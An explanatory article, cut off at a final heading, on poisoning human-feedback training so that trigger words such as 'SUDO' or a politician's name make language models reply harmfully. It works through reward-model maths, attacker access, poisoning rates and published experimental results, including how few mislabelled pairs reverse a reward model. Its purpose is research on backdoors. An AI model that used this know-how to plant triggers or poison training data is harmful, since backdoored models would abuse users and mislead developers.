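# Trigger-word backdoors in training from human feedback: how a little poisoned data can tie a keyword to toxic replies

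## How human feedback trains a language model, and what a backdoor is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of tuning a language model to produce replies people approve of. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from those comparisons to give any reply a score, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and, with slight changes in how it collected the data, for ChatGPT. Most large chat models since then have gone through some version of it.

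The data for this training comes from hired annotators, users and compilers of public datasets. Someone who supplies a small part of it can try to make the finished model reply politely to nearly every prompt but with insults or hate when the prompt contains a particular keyword. Computer scientists call a planted association like this a backdoor. Researchers began testing backdoors in RLHF in 2023, mostly on models far smaller than the commercial ones of the time.

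### From predicting text to answering questions

After pretraining alone, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and related training, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

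The standard recipe for getting from the first kind of answer to the second comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict those answers word by word. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skill, but not what to avoid, because every example is a good one.

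The contractors also ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt and two replies, one labelled as preferred. Ranking four replies yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Even honest labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a label that goes against the majority is weak evidence of bad faith.

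The pairs, drawn from about 33,000 prompts, then train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which assigns probabilities to the next word, and having the network output a single number instead, the reply's score. The input includes both the prompt and the reply, because a reply that suits one question may be useless for another. A word in the prompt can therefore change a reply's score, and a trigger depends on this.

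### The pairwise loss

Training a reward model requires a measure of how badly its scores fit the labels. The usual one is

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value of σ is the probability, according to the model, that a person would pick the chosen reply over the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a reward of 2 has no meaning until one sets it beside the reward of another reply.

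Suppose a prompt asks how to deal with a neighbour who plays the drums at night. Reply A suggests a polite word, and reply B is a string of insults. The annotator chose A, and a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which here means raising A's score and lowering B's. If the difference grows to 3, the loss drops to 0.05.

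If the labels are swapped and nothing else changes, the insults count as "chosen", the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The loss falls as B's score rises and A's drops. Nothing in the formula refers to what the replies say, so the same procedure now trains the model to score insults above politeness. The swapped pair also pushes the scores harder than the honest pair did, because the strength of the push equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. That strength is 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the swapped one.

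A few swapped labels do not reverse the preference set by many honest ones. If annotators saw this same pair again and again, and a fraction q of the labels were false, the loss would be lowest where σ(difference) = 1 − q. With a fifth of the labels false, the difference is about 1.4 in A's favour. It changes sign only when more than half are false, which an attacker who controls 1% of a dataset cannot achieve across the whole dataset. But the same attacker may have supplied nearly every pair whose prompt contains one rare keyword. A reward model that can tell prompts with the keyword from prompts without it can then fit both groups by scoring insults higher when the keyword is present and politeness higher when it is absent, which is how a backdoor in a reward model works. If ordinary users also type the keyword, honest pairs will contain it too, and the attacker will need more false pairs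 to outnumber them. Only experiments can show how much data a real network needs to learn the distinction.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the language model being trained, now called the policy, writes a reply to each prompt, and the reward model scores it without any human labelling. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO raises the probability of the words in replies that scored better than expected, lowers it for replies that scored worse, and limits how much a single update can change the policy.

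The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and replies, is

r(prompt, reply) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the model at the start of this stage. To estimate it, one samples a reply from the policy, divides the policy's probability for that reply by the starting model's, and takes the logarithm. Averaging the results over many replies gives the estimate. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

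The KL penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert describes over-optimisation as a constant risk of the method, since a policy trained to maximise the score without restraint ends up exploiting flaws in the scoring. With the penalty, the best attainable policy gives each reply its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

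As an illustration, suppose the starting model answers the drumming question with insults 1% of the time and politely otherwise, and a corrupted reward model scores the insults one point higher. The best policy then insults the user 2.7% of the time if β is 1, and 60% of the time if β is 0.2. The penalty therefore limits drift towards any rewarded behaviour, planted or legitimate, and a reply that the starting model almost never writes needs a large advantage in reward to become common. In addition, PPO learns only from replies that the policy itself has produced, so an insult that never appears in the samples is never rewarded, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

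Other methods use the preference data differently. In best-of-N training, the policy generates several replies to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the policy is trained on the selected replies by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 replies per prompt and ran the cycle three times. Lambert calls this procedure rejection sampling and reserves "best-of-N" for picking the top reply when the model is already in use, which leaves the model unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor sampling. It applies the pairwise loss directly to the policy, replacing r with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. A swapped label under DPO therefore affects the language model directly, and the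 basic version has no later stage that uses unlabelled prompts.

The three-step recipe is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, developers of leading models run many rounds of training after pretraining, and they devote a growing share of the computing to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Most of the backdoor experiments still follow the three-step recipe.

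### Poisoning, backdoors and what a poisoning rate measures

Data poisoning means adding to or altering a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A jailbreak comes later, as a prompt written to get past the safeguards of a finished model. Poisoning creates a backdoor when the planted behaviour appears only if the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is a word or string in the prompt, which can be a secret code or an ordinary term such as a politician's name.

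A backdoor is hard to notice because the harmful behaviour appears only with the trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attacker who wants the model to give harmful replies when the trigger is present and behave safely when it is absent. A backdoored model can pass any test that doesn't include the trigger, whereas a model that turned hateful on every prompt would fail the first routine test. Poisoning doesn't have to create a backdoor, though. Baumgärtner and colleagues study an attacker who wants a model to praise or disparage a company such as Coca-Cola or Shell in its answers generally, with no trigger.

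The poisoning rate is the share of a training set that the attacker supplied or altered. The rate for a single attack depends on which training set is measured, because the stages of RLHF use different data in very different amounts. In one experiment, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to about 349,000 preference pairs from Reddit, a rate of 1%. They also put 2,000 of the poisoned replies into the set for supervised fine-tuning. That set held only one reply per prompt, so the poisoned replies made up 5.1% of it. With a second, smaller dataset, the rate was higher in the preference pairs (4.6%) than in the fine-tuning set (2.3%). Reporting only the lower rate for each dataset would be accurate, but it would make the attack seem to need less poisoned data.

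Rando and Tramèr state their poisoning rates as shares of one half of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the half in which annotators judged which reply was less harmful. 212 altered conversations are 0.5% of that half. The other half, in which annotators judged helpfulness, is about as large, and the supervised fine-tuning used both. The 212 conversations are roughly 0.25% of the two halves together.

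### Two points of entry

An attacker can poison the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, but supervised learning of any kind has this weakness. RLHF adds two more targets, the preference labels and the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

Whoever ranks the replies decides which one counts as chosen, and the reward model learns what people want only from those rankings. InstructGPT's labels came from contractors who had passed a screening test. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that such labels are expensive, so many developers instead rely on public preference datasets, which offer no such control over who did the ranking.

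Ouyang and colleagues took all their reinforcement learning prompts from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface. They used at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal information. These prompts had no labels. Rando and Tramèr observe that a person who contributes at this stage chooses neither the reply nor its score, because the policy generates the reply and the reward model scores it. If the reward model is sound, an attacker who controls only the prompts has little influence and can only exploit mistakes the reward model already makes.

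If prompts from the preference data are reused in the reinforcement learning stage, an annotator who writes a prompt and ranks the replies to it can affect both. Rando and Tramèr assume this reuse, following Anthropic's published procedure. Lambert notes that the InstructGPT paper does not document whether prompts were shared between stages. An experiment that reuses poisoned prompts in this way cannot by itself separate the effect of the labels from that of the prompts.

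## Which words can serve as triggers, and who could plant them

A trigger can be a common word, such as a politician's name, or a secret string. The choice determines who sets off the backdoor, who is harmed by it and how likely anyone is to find it. It also limits who could plant the backdoor. For example, someone who can only mislabel other people's prompts cannot introduce a secret string.

### Common words and secret strings

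Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, tried to make models reply more toxically to prompts that contained a common word. Their triggers were "iPhone", "China", "USA" and the name of a political figure whom the paper does not identify. Once a model with such a backdoor is in use, users can trigger it unknowingly, without any further action by the attacker. A student who asks for a summary of the politician's voting record gets an abusive answer, and the politician's reputation may suffer as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps producing negative comments about a political figure could influence public opinion. With "iPhone" as the trigger, the victims would be Apple and anyone who asks about its phones.

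The main trigger in Rando and Tramèr's experiments was "SUDO", after the command that gives a Linux user administrator rights. The attacker is also the user here, and adds the string to a request that the model would normally refuse. The backdoor then makes the model comply. Other users don't see this behaviour because they never type the string, so the people harmed are those the attacker uses the answer against. A secret string is much less useful for producing toxic replies, since an attacker gains little from receiving them. Other people could still get toxic replies if the attacker hid the string in a web page or an email that someone else pasted into the model.

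A backdoor triggered by a common word is hard to recognise, even though many users would see the hostile replies and some would complain. Language models also pick up hostile associations from ordinary text. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended to respond toxically to prompts containing a particular name, and they link this to unregulated training data. A developer who investigated the complaints could therefore attribute the replies to ordinary text rather than poisoning. Searching the training data for the politician's name wouldn't settle the question, because most of the results would be unpoisoned prompts.

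Testers are very unlikely to type a secret string by chance, but several hundred prompts that end in the same odd string look suspicious to anyone who reads the data. Finding a trigger without knowing what to look for is harder, and researchers have built tools specifically for it.

The two kinds of trigger differ in how likely other people are to type them. Rando and Tramèr trained reward models with six more triggers, including "BeHarmfulNow", a row of question marks and a single dollar sign, and all of them worked about as well as "SUDO". Many people end prompts with several question marks, so that backdoor would not stay private for long. A reward model can apparently learn to respond to almost any string, so an attacker can choose one based on who should set it off.

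### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can be a change in punctuation, sentence structure or style rather than a particular word. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, collect examples from earlier attacks. The simplest are a misspelling or the letters "cf" in front of a film review. In others, the attacker replaces full stops with exclamation marks, rearranges the sentence, or rewrites the instructions for an exam question in mock-Shakespearean English. Zhou and colleagues consider triggers based on syntax, meaning or style stealthier and more natural than those based on particular words.

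In *GREAT* (October 2025), Dutta, Xu and colleagues applied this idea to training from human feedback. Their trigger combines anger with a request for help with violence, and the backdoored model is meant to give harmful help only when both are present. They used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry remarks about subjects such as sport, work and politics, in tones from sarcastic to blunt. Three people checked 470 of these and judged about 97% to be angry.

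The attack adds a small, representative selection of angry remarks to violent prompts in the preference data and swaps the labels. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Dutta and colleagues tested it with angry remarks absent from its training data to see whether it had learned to respond to anger or had only memorised certain sentences. They report that the backdoor carried over to the new remarks considerably better than backdoors with fixed triggers did.

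But GPT-4.1 wrote both the new remarks and the training remarks, and most of the new ones concerned the same scenarios. The test is therefore good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence about how the model would treat real angry people, who may write quite differently.

This kind of trigger partly resembles both the politician's name and "SUDO". As with a common word, people who know nothing about the backdoor can set it off. But it produces help with violence, which is closer to what the "SUDO" attacker wants than an insult is, and which endangers third parties. Searching the training data for a suspicious word would not find the trigger, because no single word has to appear.

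### A keyword in the prompt or a brand in the reply

In a poisoning attack, a company's name can be the trigger or something the attacker wants the model to talk about. If "Coca-Cola" is the trigger, the attack affects people who mention it in their prompts. Someone who asks whether Coca-Cola contains more sugar than orange juice might get an insult, while someone who asks for a drink to serve at a party gets a normal answer. In the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the person planning the party would also be a target, because the attacker wants the model to bring up Coca-Cola and praise it even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

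In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) call one of their attacks "content injection" and report that poisoning a small fraction of the data was enough to change a model's behaviour.

The two attacks need different tests. Testing a keyword in the prompt means comparing replies to prompts with and without it. Testing for a brand in the reply means measuring how often and how favourably the model mentions it across ordinary prompts. Success rates from the brand test are weak evidence of whether a keyword can make a model toxic. The same name can also appear in both the prompt and the reply, as when a prompt about the iPhone produces a hostile remark about the iPhone.

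### Keyword attacks before RLHF

That last example comes from Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They first attacked a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any review that mentioned the film "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive, so they added 50 examples to its training set of 67,439, an increase of 0.07%. When the added examples contained the title, the classifier labelled all 100 negative test sentences that mentioned it as positive. Its accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

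Wallace and colleagues then used an optimisation procedure to replace the title in the poisoned examples with different words that push the model's parameters in much the same direction. With 50 of these concealed examples, the classifier still misclassified 49% of the test sentences. A developer who searched the training data for the title would not have found the poisoned examples.

Controlling generated text took more effort. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively after the words "Apple iPhone". Even when the poisoned examples named the phone, the model needed at least 50 of them before it began to produce negative sentences. With 150 poisoned examples that did not name the phone, human readers judged nearly 20% of the model's continuations to be negative.

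*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) describes an attack closer to the one in which a keyword leads to abuse. Its poisoned samples are otherwise harmless paragraphs with a trigger near the beginning and a highly toxic sentence later on. One trigger was the phrase "albert and james", which few people would type by accident. Another was "love", which is so common that users of a public chatbot would almost certainly notice a backdoor tied to it.

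Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, applied the attack to instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each with a written instruction. They tested whether poisoning a few tasks would affect tasks that the attacker had never touched. They trained models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half for judging sentiment and half for detecting toxic language, and placed poisoned examples in five of them. They again aimed to make the models treat "James Bond" as positive.

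With 100 mislabelled examples in its training data, a model with 3 billion parameters misread 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. These texts came from 13 tasks the model had not been trained on, including hate-speech detection, so a website that used such a model as a moderator could let abuse through. Other phrases also worked as triggers, even "this talentless actor", which the model learned to treat as praise. The training sets were small, so 100 examples made up roughly 2% of the data.

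In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whose text contained the trigger phrase. The poisoned models' answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. Model size had opposite effects in the two attacks. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as easy to fool about sentiment as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost an average of 25 points of accuracy, while the 770-million-parameter model lost 37.

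In these experiments the attacker supplied the outputs that the models learned to reproduce. Training from human feedback gives an attacker less direct control, so the count of 100 examples may not apply there.

### What four kinds of attacker can reach

A model provider has the most control. Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has published, and Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker can upload a backdoored one. The provider chooses all of the original training data and can also edit the model's parameters directly. One attack in the survey changes only the numbers that represent the trigger word. The developer's later fine-tuning may erase the backdoor, so another attack in the survey plants it in deeper layers, because fine-tuning mostly changes the top ones. Reward models carry the same risk. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the public site Hugging Face, and a developer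 who does this relies on whoever trained the reward model.

A hired annotator may control a significant share of the preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. If the work was divided evenly, each contractor labelled about 830 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, or 2.5%. The screening test measured how well candidates agreed with the researchers and how they handled sensitive material. It could exclude careless people, but a saboteur could pass by answering honestly.

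An annotator's ability to plant a trigger also depends on who writes the prompts. In Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote a prompt and ranked the replies to it, so Rando and Tramèr can assume that an annotator adds a secret string and then mislabels the pair. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people. OpenAI had already partly separated them, since customers wrote about 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. An annotator who can't influence the prompts could still choose a common word as the trigger and mislabel every pair they see that contains it. But if 40 annotators shared the work evenly, this person would see only about one in 40 of those pairs, and honest colleagues would label the rest.

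A contributor to a public dataset can write the whole entry, including the prompt, both replies and the label. Wan and colleagues point out that the compilers of Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks, encouraged anyone to submit data, and that Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand public datasets. The contributor may not need to corrupt any labels. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues changed only the task instructions, not the examples or their labels, and report success rates above 90% on four datasets.

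Someone may check what contributors submit, so Wan and colleagues also tried poisoned examples whose labels were all correct. This weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 100 of these examples, the model misread 55.6% of the test texts, compared with 92.8% when the labels did not have to be correct.

Ordinary users need the least access but also have the least control. They supply only prompts, unless the developer also trains on their ratings, which makes them unscreened annotators. Wallace and colleagues mention past, cruder attacks of this kind on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

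Developers have said that they train on what users type. OpenAI took InstructGPT's prompts from the Playground, its test interface, where it repeatedly showed customers a notice about this. It left out prompts from customers who had built its models into their own products. Chen and colleagues cite help pages from April 2024 in which OpenAI said it might train on users' content and Anthropic said its training data came partly from users. Those statements show that the route existed in 2024, but not how many conversations either company selected or what it filtered out.

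### How many users the attack would need

Chen and colleagues claim that only 2 to 10 malicious users could poison 1% of the prompts for reinforcement learning. They assume training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, so the attackers would have to supply between 40 and 200. They also assume that a user contributes 37.56 prompts on average, a figure they attribute to InstructGPT. Dividing by that average and rounding up gives 2 to 6 users, rather than the 2 to 10 they claim.

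The average of 37.56 prompts per customer appears to be a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues report that customers supplied an average of 6.01 prompts each to the training set for reinforcement learning and 31.55 each to the validation set, which is used to check the model during development. These add up to 37.56, but the researchers split the data by user, so no customer belongs to both groups and the averages should not be added. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had 31,144 prompts, more than Chen and colleagues assume. The table below repeats the calculation with each average and with OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user.

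| Prompts in the training set | Prompts needed for 1% | Users at 37.56 each | Users at 6.01 each | Accounts at the limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 6 | 34 | 1 |
| 31,144 | 312 | 9 | 52 | 2 |

The last column matters most because an attacker has no reason to type only as much as the average customer. If every prompt reached the training set, one or two busy accounts would be enough, even fewer than Chen and colleagues claim.

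The claim depends on that condition, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. They ran their experiments offline on public datasets, with the crafted prompts already in the training data. A real developer selects and filters prompts before training. OpenAI, for instance, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, which would catch an attacker who submitted many variations on one text.

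Random sampling is a bigger obstacle. Suppose users have typed a million eligible prompts and the developer draws 20,000 at random. If 200 of the million are crafted, about four will enter the training set, a poisoning rate of 0.02%. To reach 1%, the attacker would have to supply about 10,000 of the million, or 200 prompts from each of 50 accounts. With a hundred million eligible prompts, the attacker would need 5,000 accounts for a training set of the same size.

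## Poisoned preference labels: teaching the reward model to reverse its judgement

An attacker who controls labels can corrupt the reward model directly. In the attack by Rando and Tramèr, an annotator writes a request for something harmful, adds the trigger at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two replies as the better one. The attacker wants a reward model that meets two conditions at once:

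r(prompt, harmful reply) < r(prompt, safe reply)

r(prompt + trigger, harmful reply) > r(prompt + trigger, safe reply)

The reward model ranks replies as honest annotators would unless the trigger is present, in which case it reverses the ranking. An attacker who wanted a model to respond to a politician's name with abuse would use the name as the trigger and label abusive replies as preferred.

### Why a few hundred labels can be enough

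The reward model can't learn this reversal by giving extra points to any prompt with the trigger. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra points would cancel out of the pairwise loss. The trigger has to change how much safety counts. As a simplified example, suppose the reward model computes

r = (1 − c × t) × s

where s is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for a harmful one, t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and c is a number learned in training. If c is 0, the safe reply is always one point ahead. If c is 2, it is one point ahead without the trigger and one point behind with it.

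Raising c from 0 to 2 lowers the loss on a mislabelled pair from 1.31 to 0.31. It doesn't change the loss on the honest pairs, where t is always 0, since no honest annotator has a reason to end a prompt with "SUDO". The attacker therefore mainly needs enough examples for the network to learn the pattern before training ends, and the poisoned share of the whole dataset matters less.

A real network isn't given a variable that marks the trigger, so it must learn from the examples which part of the prompt matters. Disputed labels make this harder, and an unpoisoned reward model disagrees with about 27% of the human labels in Anthropic's data. If an attacker picks pairs at random and flips their labels, roughly a quarter of the flipped labels will match the unpoisoned model's ranking, and those pairs don't teach the reward model to reverse its judgement.

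### How far the judgement reversed

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset, about 42,500 pairs. They added "SUDO" to some prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They then trained reward models from Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs, once as written and once with the trigger added to every prompt. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the safe reply the higher score.

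| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

With no poisoned data, adding "SUDO" made almost no difference to accuracy. With 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%), the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, and at 5% poisoning it fell to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer running the usual test would have seen nothing wrong.

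An accuracy below 50% means that the model has reversed its judgement. If the trigger only confused the model, it would pick the safe reply about half the time, and with 2,200 pairs chance would rarely move that figure by more than two points. A model that is right 28.2% of the time still distinguishes safe replies from harmful ones, but it scores the harmful one higher in 71.8% of pairs. This is close to the limit of 25.6%, which a model with 74.4% accuracy would score if it reversed every judgement. That explains why doubling the poison from 5% to 10% lowered accuracy by only one more point.

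A reward model that scored safe and harmful replies about equally would also be of little use to the attacker, because reinforcement learning would then not favour the harmful ones.

The size of the score differences also points to reversal. For each test pair, Rando and Tramèr plotted the safe reply's score lead over the harmful reply without the trigger against its lead with the trigger. In unpoisoned models, the two leads rose together. In poisoned models, the pairs with the largest leads for the safe reply without the trigger tended to have the largest leads for the harmful reply with it. If the trigger had only confused the reward model, the two leads would have been uncorrelated. The negative correlation grew stronger with more poisoned data.

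The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 13B model's accuracy with the trigger was slightly higher at 4% poisoning than at 3%, so gaps of a point or two in the table mean little.

The reward models started from language models already fine-tuned on the poisoned data, including the harmful replies marked as preferred, so the 212 pairs influenced each reward model twice. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean.

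These results concern only the reward model. Getting the tuned language model to behave the same way took considerably more poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap under DPO, where models trained with 10% poisoned pairs learned the planted preference but only partly followed it in their replies.

Rando and Tramèr counted a reply as harmful if an annotator judged the other reply to be less harmful. The harmful reply could be courteous advice on committing a crime. They did not use a toxicity classifier, which might rate such advice as harmless.

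### The choice of trigger and examples

Rando and Tramèr also tried other triggers, including a single dollar sign, which worked about as well as "SUDO". Some unpoisoned prompts about money probably contain dollar signs too, but few would end with one, so the network may have learned to respond to the position as well as the character.

They also tested whether an attacker could do better by choosing which pairs to poison. One version poisoned the pairs whose two replies a clean reward model scored furthest apart on harm, which should avoid wasting effort on disputed labels. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, this worked less well than a random choice, leaving accuracy on triggered prompts at 49.1% rather than 42.5%. At 3% it worked better, with accuracy at 29.0% against 38.2%, and at 5% there was no difference.

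Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only conversations on one topic, such as murder. At 0.5% poisoning, accuracy with the trigger was 54.4%, so the model's judgement was much worse but not reversed. From 1% upwards it reversed, and at 5% accuracy was 29.2%. They tested all their models on the same general pairs, so a reward model that had seen the trigger with only one kind of harm also reversed its judgement on others.

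They conclude that careful selection and random selection work about equally well. The gap between the two methods is larger than that suggests at 0.5% and 3%, but each does better at one of them, so an attacker has no clear reason to be selective, and an annotator could poison whatever pairs came up.

The reversal may also extend beyond judgements of harm. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested Rando and Tramèr's released 7B reward model, which was trained with 10% poisoned data, on questions with true and false answers. On the question of which US state produces the most peaches, the model scored the correct answer, "California", above "Georgia". When "SUDO" was added after the question, it scored "Georgia" higher.

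The study includes only cases in which the preference flipped, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In some of them, the two replies' scores could have been so close that any extra word would have changed the preference. But the example is what one would expect if the trigger reversed how the model scores replies in general, not only harmful ones.

### Sentiment, length and brand names

Other researchers have used poisoned preferences to make models misjudge sentiment, write longer replies or mention a brand. None of them tried to make a model toxic, and only one of the three studies below ran a harm classifier, as a side check.

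Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *BadGPT* as the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models. Their attacker is a model provider who controls the whole training process, not an annotator. They used 50,000 IMDB film reviews in place of human preferences and had the model classify each review as positive or negative. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the trigger was "cf".

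With 10% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy on clean prompts was 92.47%, almost the same as the 92.72% of an unpoisoned one. On prompts with the trigger, the attack succeeded 97.23% of the time. Shi and colleagues then used this reward model to tune GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the attack succeeded on 98.37% of prompts with the trigger. In one example, the tuned model called a review negative, but called it positive when the question contained "cf".

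These rates look much more impressive than those for "SUDO", but the task was easier because the answer was one of two words and the correct one was rarely in dispute. The reward model may not have learned to reverse its judgement. A model that is right 92.47% of the time would be wrong 92.47% of the time if it reversed every judgement, and the reported success rate is higher than that. It may instead have learned a simpler rule, such as always preferring "positive" after "cf", which would fit both published examples. The two-page paper does not define its success rate precisely enough to settle this.

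In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued that annotators can usually change only the rankings, and that strings such as "cf" and "SUDO" are easy to spot. Their trigger was a question beginning with "How", which users often type. They aimed to make the model's replies longer, because companies commonly charge by the length of generated text.

Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, selects pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter reply. It excludes those where swapping the labels would most damage the model's safety training, then swaps the labels on the remaining pairs with the biggest difference in length. The researchers swapped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs and used the altered dataset to train models based on LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B.

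The clean reward model gave the longer reply the higher score in only 32.9% of test pairs with a "How" question. After poisoning, this rose to 64.8%. For other questions it hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 44.3%. The reward model had reversed its preference about length, but only when the trigger was present. Its accuracy in judging safety on "How" questions fell from 71.0% to 60.2%, so its safety judgement became worse but did not reverse.

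Unlike "SUDO", "How" also appears in honestly labelled pairs, which train the reward model against the attack. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained "How", so with 5% of all pairs poisoned, the attacker must have swapped more than a fifth of the "How" labels. In a dataset of 330,000 pairs, 5% is 16,500 labels, compared with the 212 that were enough to reverse a reward model's judgement after "SUDO". The comparison is loose, because the goals and datasets differ and Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of labels that would make the "How" trigger work. Still, it fits the argument that a common-word trigger needs many more false labels.

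After reinforcement learning, the poisoned language model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of other questions. The average answer to a "How" question grew by 15.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), from 65.3 to 80.8, while the average answer to other questions grew by 8.8. Only about 7 of the additional tokens were therefore specific to the trigger "How", and the rest came from a general drift towards longer answers.

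Wang and colleagues also used a classifier to check what share of the replies was harmful.

| | Questions with "How" | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1.87% | 8.49% |
| RankPoison | 2.61% | 14.26% |
| Random label swaps among suitable pairs | 9.70% | 19.60% |

RankPoison made replies to ordinary questions noticeably more harmful but barely affected replies to "How" questions, which is the opposite of what a toxicity backdoor should do. The comparison with the clean model is essential because "How" questions drew fewer harmful replies even before poisoning.

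Wang and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to toxicity, because it concerned the tone of the replies. They used the same method, without a trigger, to encourage exclamation marks, and their measure of how often these appeared in replies rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. However, the selection method assumes that the attacker can see the entire preference dataset, which an ordinary annotator can't.

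For their brand attack, which uses no trigger, Baumgärtner and colleagues built poisoned pairs for six names (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), with either praise or criticism as the aim. Google's PaLM 2 model rewrote good replies to mention the name in the desired tone. The attackers then added three kinds of pair:

- the rewritten reply preferred over one that annotators had rejected
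- the rewritten reply preferred over one that mentioned the name in the opposite tone
- a rejected reply without the name preferred over one that mentioned it in the opposite tone.

The hardest test compared the rewritten reply with the original good reply, a pairing that never occurred in training. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a clean reward model scored the flattering rewrite above the original 30.5% of the time and the critical rewrite above it 13.9% of the time. For models trained with 4.6% of the pairs poisoned, the rates were 95.2% and 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

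With 1% of the Reddit data poisoned, the reward models chose the rewrites about 90% of the time. But the clean model already chose them 62% to 67% of the time, possibly because it scored PaLM 2's writing higher than that of Reddit users. The change from the clean model therefore measures the poison's effect better than the final 90% does, and by this measure the attack was much weaker on Reddit than on Anthropic's data.

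The reasoning about "SUDO" partly applies here, because a brand name in the reply can signal which answer to prefer. If few honest pairs mention Shell, few will contradict the poisoned ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often the name appeared and in what tone, but not toxicity, so a critical paragraph about Shell would count as a successful attack even if it were civil.

### One user's votes

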